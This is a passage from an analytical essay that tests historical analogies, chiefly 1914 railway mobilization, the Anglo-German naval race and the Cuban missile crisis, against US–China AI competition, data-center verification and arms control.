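| Who controls it? | States | States and many others | Mostly companies | Companies, and anyone with a copy of published weights |
| Can a victim tell who used it? | Yes | Often not | Not applicable | Often not |

Like a railway, a data center can be seen from the outside, but its purpose is hard to tell, as with a cyber tool. In war, a railway line to the Polish frontier was useful mainly for sending an army there. The computers in a data center can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model or analyze military targets in the afternoon. A rival that watches this capacity grow without knowing what it is for may be more alarmed than if it saw nothing.

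Arms control has run into the problem of verification before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many inspections each would allow on its territory every year. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where tests were hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might likewise cover the construction of data centers but leave out what happens inside them.

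Gavin somewhat exaggerates how open the railways were. Anyone could count the tracks, but on 28 July German intelligence wrongly believed that two Russian districts had mobilized. He also calls Germany's war plans an open secret. That is fair for the march through Belgium, but not for the surprise attack on Liège, which Moltke's staff hid even from the chancellor.

A developer can interrupt a training run and resume it later. This flexibility makes a halt easier to carry out but harder to prove. An army that goes home leaves empty barracks at the frontier, whereas a developer that says it has stopped training looks much the same from outside whether or not it has. AI commitments may therefore be less likely than mobilization to lock in those who make them, but more likely to alarm their rivals.

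Rendall and colleagues discuss the danger that people racing to build AI could lose control of it altogether. The railways of 1914 posed no comparable danger, because the trains went where staff officers sent them even as governments lost control of events. Anyone worried mainly about losing control of AI will learn very little from the July Crisis.

### Political rivalry and weak institutions

Gavin warns against explaining wars by technology. "Railways did not cause World War I," he writes, and he criticizes international relations scholars for focusing on whether a weapon makes attack easier. He attributes the war to political conflicts. France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, Austria-Hungary feared Serbian nationalism, and Germany's ambitions made all its neighbors suspicious. Europe's trains are much faster now, but the French don't worry about how quickly they could carry a German army.

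On this view, a forecast about AI should start with relations between the United States and China, which involve a good deal of rivalry. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, worries about President Trump's talk of a race that only one side can win. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. A long computing contract would matter much less if only the companies were racing.

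But politics and technology are hard to separate. Germany feared Russia largely because of what Russia could do once its railways were finished. Gavin concedes that hopes of a short, decisive war made governments more willing to gamble. Kempkey and colleagues take a similar middle position. They think AI opens no new route from a small war to a great-power war but makes the old routes more dangerous. For example, a great power that arms a smaller ally has often been able to restrain it, or to deny being involved. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions make both harder. That worry fits 1914 rather well, since Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Vienna only in the last days of the crisis, when he had very little time.

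Gavin also points to weak institutions. Armies had learned to move much faster than governments could gather, share and discuss information. He imagines a Europe with something like the United Nations, where rivals could talk, a NATO in which allies could coordinate their plans, and national security councils that brought ministers and generals together. The councils might have helped most, because a chancellor who sat on one would have had a better chance of learning about Liège before the final days of July.

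A permanent international forum might have done little to prevent the war, because a forum depends on governments being willing to use it. The great powers had no such forum, but their ambassadors had met in London during the Balkan Wars and kept the conflict from spreading. Grey proposed a similar conference on 26 July 1914, and Germany turned it down.

Gavin's three institutions all exist now, but they bring together governments or parts of governments, and most frontier AI belongs to companies. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that neither race was regulated in any meaningful sense and that only money and physical limits held them back. That claim became slightly too strong two months later, when the European Commission gained the power to keep models off the EU market, but it still seems right about the race between the superpowers.

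### Opposite lessons from the same year

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at CSIS's online event *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020) on 6 November 2020. Asked what worried him, he said, "Let me start in 1914." According to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*, he was thinking of cavalry with lances charging machine guns. The officers who ordered such charges had ridden in trains and talked on telephones, but had not thought through how industry would change the battlefield. Groen feared that a staff using traditional methods against an enemy with AI would be just as helpless.

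He had seen those methods as an intelligence officer, when he briefed commanders from slides made the day before and knew units under fire to wait while a headquarters worked out how to support them. He concluded that the armed forces should adopt AI quickly. By January 2026 this had become policy. The Pentagon strategy that calls for getting new models to the military within 30 days also aims to make the American military "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as the Kroc Institute, a peace research center at the University of Notre Dame, notes.

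Others, such as the historian Odd Arne Westad in his recent book *The Coming Storm*, cite 1914 to urge restraint. According to the review *Blundering to Armageddon*, Westad sees a similar mix of rising nationalism and great powers trying to dominate their neighbors today, and finds mutual suspicion even worse than it was then. Without relying on 1914, the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* makes the opposite case to Groen's, arguing that deterrence still depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next.

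Groen's lesson comes from the battles of August 1914 and later, while Westad's lesson of restraint comes from the diplomacy of July. Both could be right, but their advice conflicts when the same system is used in both a crisis and a war. An army that can act within an hour is harder to beat, but it also leaves its own government and its opponent less time to talk. We can't tell from the history which of these effects matters more today.

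Groen's history has its own weakness, because the armies of 1914 had already adopted machine guns and railways. Van Evera argues that their mistake was to think these favored the attacker. Buying more of them sooner would not have corrected that. Groen partly anticipates this, since he wants officers to think through what the technology means as well as acquire it, but that takes time, and his main message was to "act now". The fall of France in 1940, an example from Breaking Defense, suits his purpose better. The French had more tanks than the Germans, and mostly better-armed ones, but the Germans had put radios in as many vehicles as they could and made decisions faster.

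Neiberg (2018), in *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War*, thinks people often use history to confirm what they already believe. The lesson he draws is that strategists in 1914 had planned for one kind of crisis and got another. Most Europeans expected trouble on the Rhine or in the North Sea, and the war feared in newspapers that summer was usually a civil war in Ireland. If he is right, anyone who prepares only for an AI version of the July Crisis is repeating the strategists' mistake.

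### What Kennedy took from Tuchman

President Kennedy read *The Guns of August* in 1962, a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously urged him to attack Cuba during the crisis, and that the book was one reason he was wary. According to Humanities' *The Dramatist* (2012), he told his brother Robert and two aides on the evening of 26 October that he would not let anyone write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". He wanted any later historian to see that the Americans had made "every effort to give our adversary room to move".

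Tuchman's *The Guns of August* was not a reliable guide to how the war began. She deliberately left out Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia and Russia, and compressed everything from the assassination to the ultimatums into a single paragraph. Her story effectively starts on 1 August, with general staffs "goaded by their relentless timetables". A reader who joins the crisis at that point has missed nearly all the political decisions, so the timetables seem to determine events. Academic reviewers at the time criticized her sources and her one-sided treatment of Germany.

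Yet Kennedy drew a sensible lesson from it. Leaving the Soviet leaders a way out would have been good advice even without the war of 1914, because both sides had nuclear weapons and either could misjudge the other. Knowing the past well does not guarantee a good decision, either. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had lived through the Munich crisis of 1938 as a senior politician. In 1956 he saw Egypt's President Nasser as another dictator whom Britain must not appease, and Britain joined an invasion of Suez that ended in a humiliating withdrawal.

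It is hard to say how much Tuchman's book mattered. The remark about "The Missiles of October" comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, which is not a neutral source on his brother. The president had other reasons to distrust military advice, including the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs the year before. Donato writes that a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped turn the president against a surprise air strike, while his advisers considered parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. Neustadt and May admired this group because it used few analogies and examined the ones it used.

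A doubtful story can still be worth telling if it prompts a leader to ask a useful question, such as which options a plan would close off. But it can't be used to estimate how likely a war is, and premise 5 requires that estimate.

### The naval race and the missile crisis as alternatives

Other episodes might fit AI better. The table judges two of them alongside the railways.

| | Mobilization in 1914 | Anglo-German naval race | Cuban missile crisis |
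|---|---|---|---|
| Closest AI counterpart | Automated retaliation | The development race | A crisis over a rival's new capability |
| Main likeness | Peacetime plans leave few options in a crisis | Each side spends more because the other does | Leaders have days to respond to a new danger |
| Main difference | AI is easier to redirect and harder to observe | Battleships did not help to design better battleships | Aerial photographs revealed the missiles |
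| Doubt about the history | Whether Germany wanted to stop | Whether the race helped cause the war | For years the public had a false account of how it ended |

The naval race resembles AI development in its long building times and enormous budgets. According to figures cited in *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today* (Chong and Hall, 2014), Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany 17 from 1906 to 1912. Over the same period, Germany's naval budget nearly doubled and Britain's rose by more than 40 percent. Germany gained no advantage from the buildup and made an enemy of Britain.

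The naval race between Britain and Germany had largely ended before the war. By 1914 Germany had accepted that Britain would stay ahead at sea, and relations were improving. Neiberg notes that sailors from the two fleets were getting drunk together at Kiel when the archduke was shot. This gives some hope that the weaker side in an AI race might also give up trying to win. The comparison is uncertain, though, because a lead in AI might make further advances easier, whereas a lead in battleships did not make the next ones easier to build.

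The Cuban missile crisis is a closer match than 1914 for a military confrontation between nuclear powers. Kennedy had six days to deliberate in secret, from 16 to 22 October 1962, because a spy plane had photographed the launch sites before they were ready. A government that discovered an intrusion into its nuclear command network might have no comparable evidence and less time to deliberate.

The public account of the crisis was also wrong for a long time. Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes a magazine article, written soon afterwards by two of Kennedy's friends, in which the president "never lost his nerve" and only Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Anyone filling in Neustadt and May's lists in the 1960s would have put Kennedy's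 refusal to trade under "known", and might have concluded that firmness alone had worked.

### What Chong and Hall keep from 1914

Chong and Hall reject the popular comparison of China to imperial Germany and the United States to Britain. Germany had Russia on its border and Britain could starve without command of the sea, so both feared for their survival. Neither China nor the United States faces that kind of threat from the other's conventional forces, and nuclear weapons make conquest close to suicidal. Many European leaders also believed that nations had to fight for survival as animals do, a view now confined to the fringes. The alignment of 1914 was also partly luck, because Britain's understanding with Russia was under such strain that, after a few more years of peace, the popular comparison today might have been to a rivalry between Britain and Russia.

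Chong and Hall use only three parts of the 1914 story, including alliance commitments and nationalism. France feared losing Russia as an ally and so accepted the risk of a war over the Balkans, while Britain kept its own promises vague and left Germany hoping it would stay out. Chong and Hall saw similar tendencies among America's partners in Asia, some of which were binding themselves more tightly while others avoided choosing sides. Nationalism matters because a government that relies on nationalist supporters at home has less room to compromise abroad, as the Tsar's ministers told him in July 1914. Chong and Hall thought China's patriotic education campaign since the 1990s carried the same risk.

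This piecemeal approach suits AI better than a search for a modern equivalent of the railway timetable, because each part can be checked separately against present facts. But all three parts come from one war, and the disputes Chong and Hall described have not led to war between the United States and China in the twelve years since they wrote.

Their third part, repeated crises, may apply most directly to AI. Each crisis before 1914 left grievances behind, convinced the losers to stand firm next time, and made people complacent. The French socialist Jean Jaurès said that Europe had been through so many crises without war that "it has almost ceased to believe in the threat". Accidents with automated systems could cause similar complacency. In the 2010 flash crash, the stock market recovered most of its losses within an afternoon, and officials who have seen several scares end that way may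 be slow to react to one that does lasting damage.
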